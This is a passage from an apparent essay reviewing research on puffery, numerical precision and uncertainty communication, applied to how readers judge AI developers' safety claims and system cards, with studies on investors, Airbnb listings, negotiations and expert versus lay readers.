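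Padfield tested the courts' assumption in *Is Puffery Material to Investors?* In 2007 he surveyed 202 people, mostly students, and analysed the answers of the 45 who had made an investment decision of their own. He showed them five statements that judges had dismissed as puffery and asked whether each would be important in deciding whether to buy the company's shares.

| Statement | Investors who called it important |
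|---|---|
| Expected annual growth of 10% to 30% over the next several years | 84% |
| Demand for a product "is exceeding our expectations" | 62% |
| A merger is progressing "faster than we thought it would" | 53% |
| The company believes earnings can keep growing faster than sales | 47% |
| "We feel very, very good about the robust growth we're experiencing" | 33% |

The judges had concluded that no reasonable investor could find these statements important, but at least a third of Padfield's investors disagreed about each one. The sample was small, so the true figure for the last statement could plausibly be from 21% to 48%, though even 21% is well above zero. The statement with percentages scored highest and the purest expression of feeling scored lowest, so these investors may have discounted vague wording without ignoring it.

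Osovsky objects that Padfield asked about each statement directly, which isn't how investors normally encounter them. Asking people about a sentence encourages them to think it matters. The same investors might have skimmed past it in a real annual report, or noticed it and bought the shares for other reasons.

### Choice

Osovsky therefore ran an experiment that measured decisions. She asked 465 American investors to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four companies, after reading a short disclosure from each. She based the disclosures on real lawsuits but changed the names. One group saw puffery from all four companies and another saw none. A third group saw puffery from two companies and neutral statements from the other two, and the fourth saw the reverse. Her main comparison was between the third and fourth groups.

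| Company and its puffery | Average with puffery | Average without | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techo: famous investors are interested, and Bill Clinton has agreed to be affiliated | $2,974 | $2,240 | +$734 (+$200 to +$1,270) |
| Mednic: a "top flight leadership team" | $3,666 | $3,413 | +$253 (−$370 to +$880) |
| National Home Loans: strong internal controls and "a very high degree of ethics" | $1,556 | $1,407 | +$149 (−$230 to +$530) |
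| Vidi Games: "high-quality, compelling" content | $2,205 | $2,538 | −$333 (−$810 to +$150) |

Only the difference for Techo was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Osovsky concludes that the courts' assumption is usually correct, but that an unusually strong statement can be an exception.

Techo's statement was too specific to count as general praise. It named Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Goldman Sachs among the interested investors, and a determined reader could have asked some of them whether it was true. The judge in the original case had called it puffery, but it is much more specific than "top flight". So the experiment may mainly show that people respond to concrete claims and that courts sometimes give such claims the protection meant for vague ones.

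The other three results support the courts less than they appear to, because the intervals in the table, calculated from Osovsky's published standard errors, are wide. The praise for Mednic could have changed investment by anywhere from -11% to +26%. The average effect across the three companies was only $23, which fits the view that investors ignored the praise, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect for any one company.

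Techo gained no apparent advantage when every company used puffery. It received $2,439 in that group and $2,652 in the group that saw none. The design partly explains this, because four companies sharing a fixed $10,000 can't all gain. But AI developers also compete for customers, and almost all of them call their models safe. General praise may do little for any one developer while still making people more comfortable with the whole industry, which this experiment could not have detected.

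Much larger studies have looked at real sales. The University of Missouri's *Why ‘charming’ matters* (2026) describes Michael Thomas's research on the wording of Airbnb listings. Hosts often revise a description while the property stays the same, so he could compare a home's bookings before and after a change. The African Marketing Confederation's *Are vague claims good for your brand?* (2026) reports that he used more than 219,000 listings and had an AI system break the descriptions into separate claims. The system identified puffery by legal standards, which he checked against real court cases.

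Adding words such as "charming" or "lovely" raised bookings by roughly 0.2%, about as much as adding an objective claim about an amenity or the location. If that is a relative increase, a home with 200 booked nights a year would gain less than half a night. The effect is tiny, but it contradicts the idea that buyers ignore puffery entirely. Comparing the same listing before and after the change removes differences between properties, but that alone doesn't account for other improvements a host makes on the same day.

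The finding that puffery worked as well as an objective claim is weaker than it sounds, because adding either one had almost no effect. Guests had probably already learned what they most needed to know. A developer's first published failure rate might matter far more to a customer than a tenth listed amenity does to a guest.

Sales of online businesses show a different pattern. *Exaggerated claims help online businesses sell faster but for less*, from Washington State University, describes a 2025 study by Chase Potter and Zhonghua Zhang of more than 2,100 listings on Flippa, a marketplace for websites and online shops. Listings with puffery, such as "100% passive income", sold about 12% faster, but for an average price 66% lower.

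If a comparable business without puffery sold for $30,000, one with puffery would sell for about $10,000. Wording alone surely didn't cause so large a gap. Owners of weak businesses may exaggerate more, and owners in a hurry may both exaggerate and accept low offers. Zhang suggests that buyers take the language as a sign of urgency. That would be a more suspicious form of discounting than the courts imagine, because these buyers would be treating praise as a bad sign.

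Research on holiday rentals suggests the same. Heo (2023), in *The influence of linguistic styles*, found that listings with upbeat or confident titles tended to have lower room rates but more bookings. Hosts set the rates, so the pattern may reflect a low-price strategy more than any reaction from guests.

The research closest to AI safety statements may be about Airbnb hosts who advertise their virtues. Texas State University's *Does ‘virtue signaling’ pay off for entrepreneurs?* reports a study of 81,799 listings. Modest amounts of virtue language were associated with better results, but large amounts were associated with a loss of more than $4,964. In a follow-up experiment, almost 500 participants were more likely to see listings full of such language as dishonest. According to the paper's abstract on Newswise, the researchers expected both the benefit and the backlash to be stronger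 for hosts who seemed more credible. "Safety is our priority" is also a statement about the speaker's values that takes no effort to make. If the pattern carries over, a developer with a good reputation could gain from saying it once but lose from repeating it on every page.

### Attention

Puffery might also affect a decision without anyone believing it. *Puffery as Occlusion* (Bao, Dukes and Xiao, 2026) models it as pure noise. In the model, a buyer with limited attention wants to know how well a product would suit her compared with an alternative. Puffery makes the useful information harder to find, so she learns less before deciding. This helps the seller only if she already preferred its product, because learning more might have changed her mind.

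In a simplified example with invented numbers, a customer is choosing between models A and B. A has a 75% chance of being worth 80 to her and a 25% chance of having a flaw that makes it worthless, so it is worth 60 on average. B is worth 50 for certain. If she doesn't read A's documentation, she buys A. If she reads it, she buys A when there is no flaw and B when there is one, which gives her 72.5 on average (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50). Reading is therefore worth 12.5 to her.

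If the buyer values the time and effort of reading the document at 10, she reads it, and A makes the sale 75% of the time. If A's developer pads the document with praise until that figure rises to 15, she doesn't read it and always buys A, even though she believes none of the praise.

The padding hurts A if B is worth 70. The customer then prefers B before reading, and reading about A is worth only 7.5 to her. If the padding raises the cost of reading from 5 to 10, she buys B without reading, and A loses its 75% chance of a sale. This kind of puffery should therefore appeal most to market leaders, whose customers are already inclined to buy.

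Bao and colleagues conclude that their result undermines the legal defence, because puffery can influence a purchase even if courts are right that buyers dismiss it. But the result is theoretical, and it depends on puffery taking effort to get through. A reader can skip "our most aligned model" in a second. In a 300-page system card, dozens of tables about minor measures probably take up more attention than a few adjectives. Bao and colleagues' model is about puffery, but its logic also applies to these tables. An irrelevant figure could distract readers more than puffery does, because a careful reader has to study it before deciding that it doesn't matter.

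There is little direct evidence on how praise affects attention. Osovsky mentions several studies from the 1980s which found that puffery didn't increase the readership of magazine advertisements. That counts against the idea that praise attracts readers. The studies did not test the model's prediction that praise keeps people from reading something else.

### When outsiders contradict the claim

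After an AI developer praises its own work, evaluators, journalists and rivals usually soon publish their own findings, and readers have to weigh the two together. Two online experiments, with 160 and 210 Americans, tested how people do this with environmental claims.

Participants read about a fictitious company, which made furniture in one experiment and paper in the other. Some saw a vague claim, such as "We are an environmentally-friendly company", and others saw a specific one, such as that the company used 100% recycled paper and non-toxic chemicals. They also saw outside information that contradicted the company, either vaguely, by saying it was not environmentally friendly, or specifically, by saying it used non-recycled paper and toxic chemicals. They then rated how likely they were to buy on a scale from 1 to 7.

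| Company's claim | Outside contradiction | Furniture | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Specific | 2.02 | 2.19 |
| Specific | Vague | 2.78 | 3.36 |
| Vague | Specific | 2.45 | 2.39 |
| Vague | Vague | 2.19 | 2.52 |

When the company had made a specific claim, a specific contradiction did much more damage than a vague one, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation for furniture and nine-tenths for paper. These differences are large for this kind of study. When the claim was vague, the type of contradiction made no significant difference. Attitudes to the brand followed the same pattern. In the paper experiment, the results were consistent with people first doubting the claim and then doubting the company.

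The ratings don't give companies a reason to stay vague, even though a specific contradiction had no more effect on vague companies than a vague one. After a specific contradiction, people were about as unwilling to buy from the vague paper company as from the specific one (2.39 and 2.19). The gap was wider for furniture, but still small enough to be chance. After a vague contradiction, the specific company did clearly better in both experiments. Specific claims seem to have protected companies from vague criticism, and vague claims seem to have given little protection from criticism of either kind.

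If AI customers react similarly, a developer that publishes a failure rate has much more to fear from an evaluator who reruns the test and gets a rate five times as high than from a commentator who merely calls its model unsafe. A developer that says only that its model is the "most aligned" may be safer in court, but customers probably won't be very forgiving once something goes wrong. When a developer makes a specific claim, its critics should be specific too.

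Real contradictions in AI are rarely as direct as the one in the paper experiment, where the news report reversed the company's claim item by item. The UK AI Security Institute's finding about Astra's simulated attacks, for example, was compatible with OpenAI's 3.4%. Readers might still treat such a finding as a direct contradiction, or the developer might use the mismatch to dismiss it. The experiments tested neither possibility. They also had no group that saw a claim without a contradiction, so they can't show how much people discounted the vague claim before it was contradicted.

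Direct experience can also correct a false impression left by praise, though sometimes the impression shapes the experience. In another study that Osovsky describes, people read an advertisement that overstated the quality of a pen and then tried the pen. They came to think less of the advertisement and were less interested in buying. Modest advertising had the opposite effect. But in an experiment with coffee brewed to taste bitter, people who had read a false claim of "no bitterness" were more likely than others to call it not bitter, even after drinking it.

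### How far this applies to AI safety claims

The studies contradict the courts' claim that nobody relies on vague praise, but they support a milder version of it. A few vague words seem to have little effect on people's actual choices, and heavy praise is sometimes associated with worse results for the seller. Yet when researchers ask people what a vague claim means or whether it matters, many treat it as informative. This gap may arise partly from the questions themselves and partly because buyers can also use prices, photographs and reviews.

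However, readers who respond only slightly to general praise may still trust it too much. In the invented example of 200 releases, a general assurance justified raising a reader's confidence that a model was safe only from 50% to 51%, so a reader who moved to 60% would be trusting it too much. To find out whether readers make this mistake, researchers would have to measure both how much praise affects them and how often it is deserved. The Airbnb result covers only the effect on readers. Perhaps hosts mostly write "charming" about charming homes, in which case guests are right to respond.

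Osovsky's mortgage lender is probably the closest match to an AI developer in any of these experiments, because its statement was about ethics and internal controls, not product quality. Investors gave it $149 more on average when it praised itself, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the experiment took place a few years after a mortgage crisis, so many investors may have been unwilling to believe such a company. Customers may have no comparable prejudice against an AI developer they already like.

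Safety also differs from charm in that buyers can't see it. A guest knows within minutes whether a cottage is charming, and a disappointed one can warn others. A customer could use an AI agent for a year without seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, and so learn almost nothing about whether the praise was true. The oldest justification for puffery, that buyers can inspect the goods, is therefore especially weak here. Technical readers might discount the praise more. Alison Jing Xu's research on advertising, as the University of Illinois reports it, suggests that empty claims can annoy a product's target market.

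The studies also mainly measure whether people buy. With AI, much of the harm from misplaced trust could come after the purchase, when a user decides how closely to supervise the model. Someone might ignore the word "aligned" and choose Astra for its price and speed, but still remember the word a month later when deciding whether to check what the agent is about to delete. None of the studies measured that kind of decision, and current lawsuits against AI developers are unlikely to establish whether praise affects it if judges dismiss the praise as puffery before hearing evidence from users.

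## Whether exact numbers make a claim more believable

People tend to think a claim is more accurate when it contains an exact-looking figure, such as 47%, than a round one, such as 50%. Researchers have found versions of this *precision effect* in advertising, price estimates, advice and salary negotiations. The effect concerns how precise a number is, not whether a claim contains one. A developer that changes "about 3%" to "3.4%" may therefore gain some of its readers' trust without telling them anything about how it ran the test.

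It is unclear how much exact numbers increase trust. The effect is large in some small experiments and close to zero in one large one, and it seems to depend partly on whether readers already think the speaker is competent and honest. None of the experiments used AI safety claims.

### Why a decimal place might persuade

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant and truthful, and to give as much detail as the listener needs but no more. If a colleague says a delivery will take "a month", nobody minds much when it takes five weeks, but if she says "31 days", people assume she has checked. They take her precision as a sign of knowledge because they expect speakers to be precise only when they have grounds for it.

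Another explanation is that a precise figure makes the speaker sound confident, and people treat confidence as a sign of competence. The two explanations overlap, but they predict different results when a confident speaker clearly has no grounds for the figure. Precision shouldn't help this speaker if the effect comes from conversational norms, but it might help a great deal if the effect comes from confidence.

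Trusting precise figures is often sensible. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. But an extra digit in a human guess usually reflects extra knowledge, whereas a developer calculates a failure rate by dividing failures by trials and can report the same number of digits after 29 trials as after 5,000. People who are used to trusting precise guesses could therefore be misled by precise test results.

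A third explanation, which doesn't involve the speaker, is *anchoring*. When people see a number before making an estimate, they often start from it and adjust too little. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted less from a precise number than from a rounded one. Janiszewski and Uy suggest that precise numbers make people think on a finer scale. Someone who starts at $5,000 might move down in steps of $100, while someone who starts at $4,988 might move in steps of $10 and so stop much closer to the starting point.

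### The main experiments

Schindler and Yalch, in *It Seems Factual, But Is It* (2006), compared round numbers, which have an obvious conceptual basis (10 years is a decade), with "sharp" numbers, which have none (11 years). According to the summary in Thorsteinson's *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic* (2021), people thought an advertisement for a consumer product was more accurate when the claimed advantage over competitors was 47% or 53% than when it was 50%. Since 47% is less than 50%, people weren't simply responding to a bigger claim.

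Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer studied how the precision of a number affects people's opinion of the speaker. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments. In one, volunteers rated people who answered geography questions with more digits (20.85 miles instead of 21, for example) as more confident. The other was a price-guessing game with 163 paid participants, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. Audience members suggested prices, some round, such as $60, and others precise, such as $63. When participants chose whose advice to take in later rounds, they preferred the people who had given precise suggestions. Because they were choosing an adviser and not just giving a rating, this is fairly good evidence that precision affects behaviour, though the advisers, unlike AI developers,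 weren't selling anything.

In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) varied the unit of time instead of the number of digits. They told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The average gap between the two dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". The students took the finer unit as a promise to finish closer to the stated date.

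In another of their experiments, 84 people imagined renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike. When the battery lives were "up to 120 minutes" and "up to 180 minutes", 57% chose the cheaper, shorter-lasting device. When they were "up to 2 hours" and "up to 3 hours", only 26% did. The larger numbers might have contributed, since 30 spare minutes may sound like more than half an hour. But that wouldn't explain the calendar experiment, where people expected shorter delays when the numbers were larger.

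*The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) also tested figures with decimals, asking 112 people to estimate what a retailer had paid for a DVD drive. When the retailer stated the selling price, participants guessed a cost $8.20 below a price of $30 but only $4.70 below a price of $29.75. When a computer program had apparently averaged the prices of several shops, the gaps were $7.60 and $8.10 respectively, which were not significantly different. This counts against the finer-scale explanation, which predicts the same effect whatever the source of the number.

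Precision also mattered only when it was relevant to the question. People who read that the fifth-ranked basketball player in a league made 50.2% of his shots guessed 47.3% for the eighth-ranked player, while those who read "50%" guessed 41.0%. For the player ranked 108th, the extra decimal made no significant difference to people's guesses.

These two findings make it hard to predict how readers will react to a safety figure. OpenAI's misaligned-outcome rate for GPT-6 Astra comes from running many test tasks, so readers may see the decimal as something a computer produced. But a company chose to publish the rate and how many digits to keep. The decimal matters when comparing Astra's 3.4% with its 3.0% under the confirmation policy, but hardly matters when comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate is 18.8%. Developers usually report such rates to one decimal place, and a reader who knows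 this has little reason to conclude anything from the extra digit, because precision is informative mainly when the speaker might have been less precise.

### When readers doubt the speaker

If people take a precise number as a sign that the speaker is knowledgeable, they should stop doing so when the speaker seems ignorant or dishonest. Zhang and Schwarz tested both cases in their 2012 paper. They told 128 people that a carmaker would launch a new car in either "2 years" or "104 weeks", and asked how long any delay would probably be.

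| Source of the announcement | Expected delay after "2 years" | Expected delay after "104 weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| The company's chief research officer | 17.6 months | 9.6 months |
| A rumour on a car fans' website | 17.4 months | 13.8 months |

The finer unit reduced the expected delay significantly only when the research officer was the source. In a similar experiment with 65 people, a power company promised to end a blackout within "4 days" or "96 hours". If the company had a reputation for being trustworthy, people put the chance that power would return in the last 24 hours before the deadline at 49% after reading "96 hours" and 26% after reading "4 days". If the company had repeatedly falsified financial reports, the unit made no significant difference.

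The samples were small. The blackout experiment had about 16 people per group, which is too few to show that precision has no effect when people distrust the speaker. There is better evidence that it has less effect, because the difference in its effect between the trusted and distrusted companies was statistically significant.

Xie and Kronrod (2012), in *Is the devil in the details*, found a similar pattern with environmental advertising. Across four experiments, people with little scepticism about advertising thought a company more competent when its claims contained precise numbers. Highly sceptical people were less affected, though those who knew little about the environmental issue were susceptible too. Most AI customers know very little about jailbreak rates, so even those who distrust advertising may be impressed by a precise figure.

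Thorsteinson asked people to imagine a job offer with a salary of either $40,000 or $39,982. Some of those who received the precise offer also read that companies sometimes make overly precise offers to keep counteroffers low, and that this company might be doing so. The table shows the results for 292 people.

| Offer | Would ask for more | Average increase requested |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 29% | $6,416 |
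| $39,982 | 40% | $3,818 |
| $39,982, with a warning about the tactic | 57% | $3,390 |

The warning made people more willing to negotiate but didn't make them ask for more money. In a follow-up, some participants read that a friend inside the company had confirmed the tactic, and the precise offer still lowered counteroffers. Perceived competence didn't explain the effect in the first study, which weakens the view that precision works by making speakers seem competent. The finer-scale explanation also failed in that study. The perceived fairness of the offer did help explain the effect, at least among those who read the warning.

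These results may be compatible with Zhang and Schwarz's, because a reader can base her estimate on a number she doesn't believe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader would have guessed that a model misbehaves on 15% of difficult tasks. She then reads "3.4%", suspects that the developer chose a flattering test, and adjusts upward from it to 6%. The developer's figure has more than halved her estimate, even though she doesn't believe it. If suspicious readers of system cards behave like Thorsteinson's participants, they will be more likely to ask how many trials the developer ran, but won't adjust far enough from the developer's number.

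### When a round number does better

An exact figure can be more believable than a round one and still make a worse impression. In RPI's *Consumers Prefer Round Numbers Even When the Specific Number Is Better News* (2020), the marketing researcher Gaurav Jain reports that people's evaluations fell when a message used specific numbers. RPI gives the example of a vaccine, which people might view less favourably if it is described as 91.27% effective rather than 90%, though Jain's team hadn't tested vaccine messages. The researchers think an unusual number attracts attention, which leads people to compare it with an ideal such as 100%.

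They found the drop more pronounced when the message described something negative. A failure rate describes something negative, and the ideal is zero, so "3.4%" could make people like a model less than "about 3%" would, even if they found the exact figure more credible. But in one experiment on house prices from *The Price Precision Effect*, participants wrongly judged $395,425 to be smaller than $395,000. If failure rates worked like prices, the extra digit would make the rate seem lower. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger for failure rates.

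Confidence can also put people off. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to see a highly confident forecaster as less competent, unless the situation seemed to justify it. People with relevant expertise may likewise react badly to excessive precision.

### How well the effect replicates

FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat part of Janiszewski and Uy's research. Chandler (2023) again found that people adjust less from precise numbers, but did not find an interaction that the original paper also reported.

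Larger studies suggest that a number's precision has only a small effect. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a meta-analysis of 2,603 results, reports a large anchoring effect overall. On average, people who saw a high number gave estimates about 0.8 standard deviations above those of people who saw a low one. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that tested what makes anchoring stronger or weaker. Precision was among the factors with small or null effects.

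So a number can strongly influence people's estimates, but an extra digit may add little. On this evidence, a developer would influence readers much more by replacing an adjective with a figure than by replacing "3%" with "3.4%". The comparison is imperfect because anchoring studies measure people's estimates, not whether they believe a claim. There doesn't appear to be an equivalent meta-analysis for belief, so the case that precision makes claims more credible still rests mainly on individual experiments, many of them small.

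### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Communicators often worry that people will trust a number less if they learn how uncertain it is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, and in a news story on the BBC's website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a figure, while others also saw a range or were told in words that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. All of them then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

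| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four experiments, adding a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the range would trust the number less than one who didn't about 54% of the time, against 50% if the range had no effect. For the verbal statement, it would be about 65%. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source, while the verbal statement reduced it slightly.

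The figure in the BBC test most resembles a published failure rate, because it was a percentage with one decimal place in an ordinary news story. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and others saw 3.9% alone. Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but the range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians among the 1,531 people who answered questions.

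*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which giving a range for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths did reduce people's general trust in scientists. But in their own UK experiment with 2,309 people, a range made little difference for either current or projected deaths.

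Averages can hide disagreement among readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research in which 25% to 49% of participants thought ranges suggested honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% thought they suggested dishonesty and incompetence. A developer that publishes a range may therefore gain some readers' trust and lose that of others, with little change in the average.

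The way uncertainty is written also affects trust. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, a range in brackets after the figure didn't significantly reduce trust, but a range on its own did, and so did a margin such as "±99,000". Adding words like "estimated" or "around" to the figure had no apparent effect, even on how uncertain people thought it was.

All these figures came from official reports, scientists or statisticians. A company selling a model has a much more obvious reason to make its results look better than they are. Readers might trust it more for volunteering a weakness, or suspect that it gave a range to hide a bad result.

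### One safety result in three wordings

In the earlier example, a model failed in 17 of 500 trials. The developer could say that the model "very rarely fails", that it "fails about 3% of the time", or that its failure rate was "3.4%, interval 2.1% to 5.4%". None of these is a fully specific claim, because all three leave out what the tests involved.

Readers will probably find "very rarely fails" the least credible. WARC reports that Ganz and Grimes found specific environmental claims more credible than vague ones across many product categories. The drop in trust that van der Bles and colleagues found when uncertainty was stated in words doesn't apply here, because "very rarely" plays down the failures without expressing any doubt about how often they happen.

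A vague phrase can be less believable than an exact figure and still lead readers to a lower estimate of the failure rate. People differ widely in what they take words like "likely" to mean, and the same is probably true of "very rarely". Suppose half of readers believe the phrase and take it to mean a failure rate of 0.1%, while the other half dismiss it and assume 5%. Their average estimate is 2.55%, lower than the 3.4% they would give if they all believed the exact figure. A developer could therefore prefer the vague wording even if it knew that half its readers wouldn't believe it.

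The effect of "about 3%" is harder to predict. Research on conversation suggests that readers will allow for a wider range of true values than they would after "3.4%", and may think the speaker slightly less knowledgeable. Jain's findings suggest that they may also like the model more. The word "about" probably won't do much to signal uncertainty, though van der Bles and colleagues tested such words only with unrounded figures, such as "around 101,000". The wording may also affect people's impressions of the speaker's status and friendliness, which differed between "forty-nine minutes" and "about fifty minutes" in two experiments described in *Context, precision, and social perception*.

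Rounding may also help people use the figure. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein gave readers news stories with either precise or round numbers and tested how well they recalled the numbers and made estimates from them. As the title indicates, round numbers can be easier to think with. A customer who remembers "about 3%" a month later may be better informed than one who saw "3.4%" and forgot it.

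The version with the interval should lower trust in the developer very little compared with "3.4%" alone, and it gives readers much more information than either of the other wordings. It also follows the advice in the forum post *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* to give the exact estimate and separately state how firm it is. Rounding 12% to 10% loses information, and readers may not realise that the round number is an approximation. None of these experiments varied both the decimal and the interval, so it is unknown whether an interval cancels the authority that the decimal adds.

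Readers might also pay too little attention to how wide the interval is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people saw the figure as about equally uncertain, perhaps because they didn't know what range was normal. Most customers don't know what range is normal for an AI failure rate either. A developer that ran only 29 trials and published "3.4%, interval 0.6% to 17.2%" might get nearly as much trust as one that ran 500.

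## How technical and lay readers differ

Lay readers may judge a claim by its wording, because they can't judge much else, while experts may ask what evidence supports it. If so, changing only the wording should affect lay readers more than experts, and adding a good reason to believe the claim should affect experts more.

No experiment appears to have compared experts and laypeople as readers of a system card. The nearest evidence concerns price negotiations, advertisements, research findings and warnings about chatbots.

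### Prices that are too precise

Most research showing that precise prices anchor more strongly than round ones used amateurs. In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) tested both amateurs and professionals in five experiments with 1,320 people.

In the first experiment, amateurs and estate agents read a detailed listing for a house and stated the most they would pay. The asking price was either €980,000, which has two significant digits, or a more precise figure near it, such as €978,781.63, which has eight. A second experiment did the same with a diamond necklace and compared amateurs with jewellers and goldsmiths. The amounts below are points on the researchers' fitted curves, calculated from their published coefficients.

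| Digits in the asking price | House, amateurs | House, estate agents | Necklace, amateurs | Necklace, jewellers and goldsmiths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €602,000 | €641,000 | €117,000 | €102,000 |
| 5 | €691,000 | €724,000 | €128,000 | €127,000 |
| 8 | €779,000 | €616,000 | €138,000 | €106,000 |

Every extra digit in the price helped the seller with amateurs, but with professionals, extra digits helped only up to about the fifth and then started to hurt. The researchers' analysis suggests this was because amateurs saw precision as a sign of competence, while professionals thought less of a seller who named a price to the cent. In a third experiment, too much precision hurt the seller even without cents. Estate agents would pay €21.95 million for a chemical plant priced at €25,750,000, but only €19.85 million when the price was €25,748,637.

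The contrast between the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. In each of the first two experiments, the difference in shape between the two curves narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067 and p = 0.083). The difference was clear when the researchers pooled all five experiments, though only three of those included amateurs.

The fourth experiment tested whether giving a reason would help. Car mechanics and car salespeople considered buying a used Peugeot, and some read that the seller had adjusted an expert's appraisal to account for inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use.

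| Seller's first offer | Mechanics would pay | Salespeople would pay |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| To the nearest €10, such as €27,830 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| To the cent, such as €27,837.63 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| To the cent, with a reason | €24,222 | €23,350 |

Giving the reason raised the salespeople's limit by about €2,400, which fits the idea that experts want to know where a number came from. A fifth experiment, in which recruiters considered a job candidate's salary request, gave a similar but weaker result.

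The mechanics had worked in the car trade for about as long as the salespeople, but typically negotiated one sale a year, compared with the salespeople's 125. They responded to precision in the same way as the amateurs in the other experiments, so knowing the product didn't make them suspicious of an over-precise price. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* (2019), a preregistered follow-up, tested 400 estate agents. Some negotiated over a house and others over a motor yacht, which was outside their field. Too much precision backfired in both cases. Negotiating experience therefore seems to matter more here than knowledge of the thing for sale.

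Both papers study prices, which limits how far they apply to safety claims. A seller chooses an asking price, whereas a failure rate is supposed to be measured, and what someone will pay is not the same as what they believe. Loschelder and colleagues also suspect that the backlash depends on round numbers being normal, and doubt it would appear in share trading, where everyone quotes exact prices. System cards routinely give rates to one decimal place, so experts probably won't think less of OpenAI for publishing "3.4%", though they might react badly to "3.4127%".

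### Terms only a specialist would know

Companies can also sound exact without using a number. Alison Jing Xu and Robert Wyer showed consumers an advertisement for a fictional cleansing gel containing "Sebopur Complex" and another for a beer brewed by the "European Pilsen Method", according to the University of Illinois. Xu and Wyer call such claims puffery, although these claims are closer to unexplained jargon than to the vague praise that courts usually mean by the word.

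Consumers who thought they knew less than the advertisement's intended audience rated the products higher. They assumed the details were useful but too technical for them to understand. Those who considered themselves well informed saw the same details as an attempt to trick them and reacted negatively. So far this fits the hypothesis well.

But the split appeared only when the advertisement ran in popular media. When it ran in a publication for industry professionals, consumers generally had a positive impression, whether or not they were well informed, because they assumed the claims meant something to the specialists who read it.

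A system card looks much more like a trade publication than a launch page does, so even engineers may give an unexplained term in the card the benefit of the doubt, while the same term on the launch page impresses customers and irritates engineers. This is a guess based on advertisements for soap and beer, and the reaction depends on how much readers think they know, which can be very different from what they actually know.

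### General statements about research

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues compared laypeople with scientists more directly in *Generics in science communication* (2026). They worded each of 18 findings from psychology and medicine in three ways: as a general statement in the present tense, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". A few were safety claims, including one that a polio vaccine "is safe, well tolerated, and immunogenic in newborn infants".

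The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The ratings covered how credible each finding was (on a five-point scale), how widely it applied, and how likely the rater was to engage with it further. The table compares each group's credibility ratings for the general versions with those of laypeople. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

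| Group | Number | Difference from laypeople (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 136 | −0.22 (−0.34 to −0.11) |
| Biomedical researchers | 65 | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |
| Other scientists | 20 | −0.12 (−0.36 to +0.11) |
| Other experts | 19 | 0.00 (−0.24 to +0.23) |
| ChatGPT-5 | 50 | +1.05 (+0.90 to +1.21) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50 | +0.69 (+0.54 to +0.85) |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers were more sceptical than laypeople, but only by about a quarter of a point. The other two groups of experts didn't differ significantly from laypeople, and Peters and colleagues infer that knowledge of the field matters more than advanced education in general. They may be right, but those two groups were very small. Their intervals are wide enough to include a gap as large as the psychologists', so physicists, for example, could be just as sceptical.

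About 93% of the "laypeople" had a bachelor's degree, so the gap between specialists and the general public could be larger than the one measured here.

None of the 18 findings gave its result as a number, so the experiment doesn't show how either group would treat a failure rate. The experiment is closer to a comparison of "Astra exercises care" with "Astra exercised care in our tests". Participants overall found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the general ones (by 0.05 points) and thought they applied less widely. Hedged versions were less credible, perhaps because some used "might", which many participants disliked as too vague. On this evidence, a developer probably won't lose credibility by limiting a claim to what happened in its tests.

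### When a chatbot reads the card

The two language models differed from laypeople far more than the specialists did, and in the opposite direction. This matters when people ask a chatbot to summarise a system card instead of reading it.

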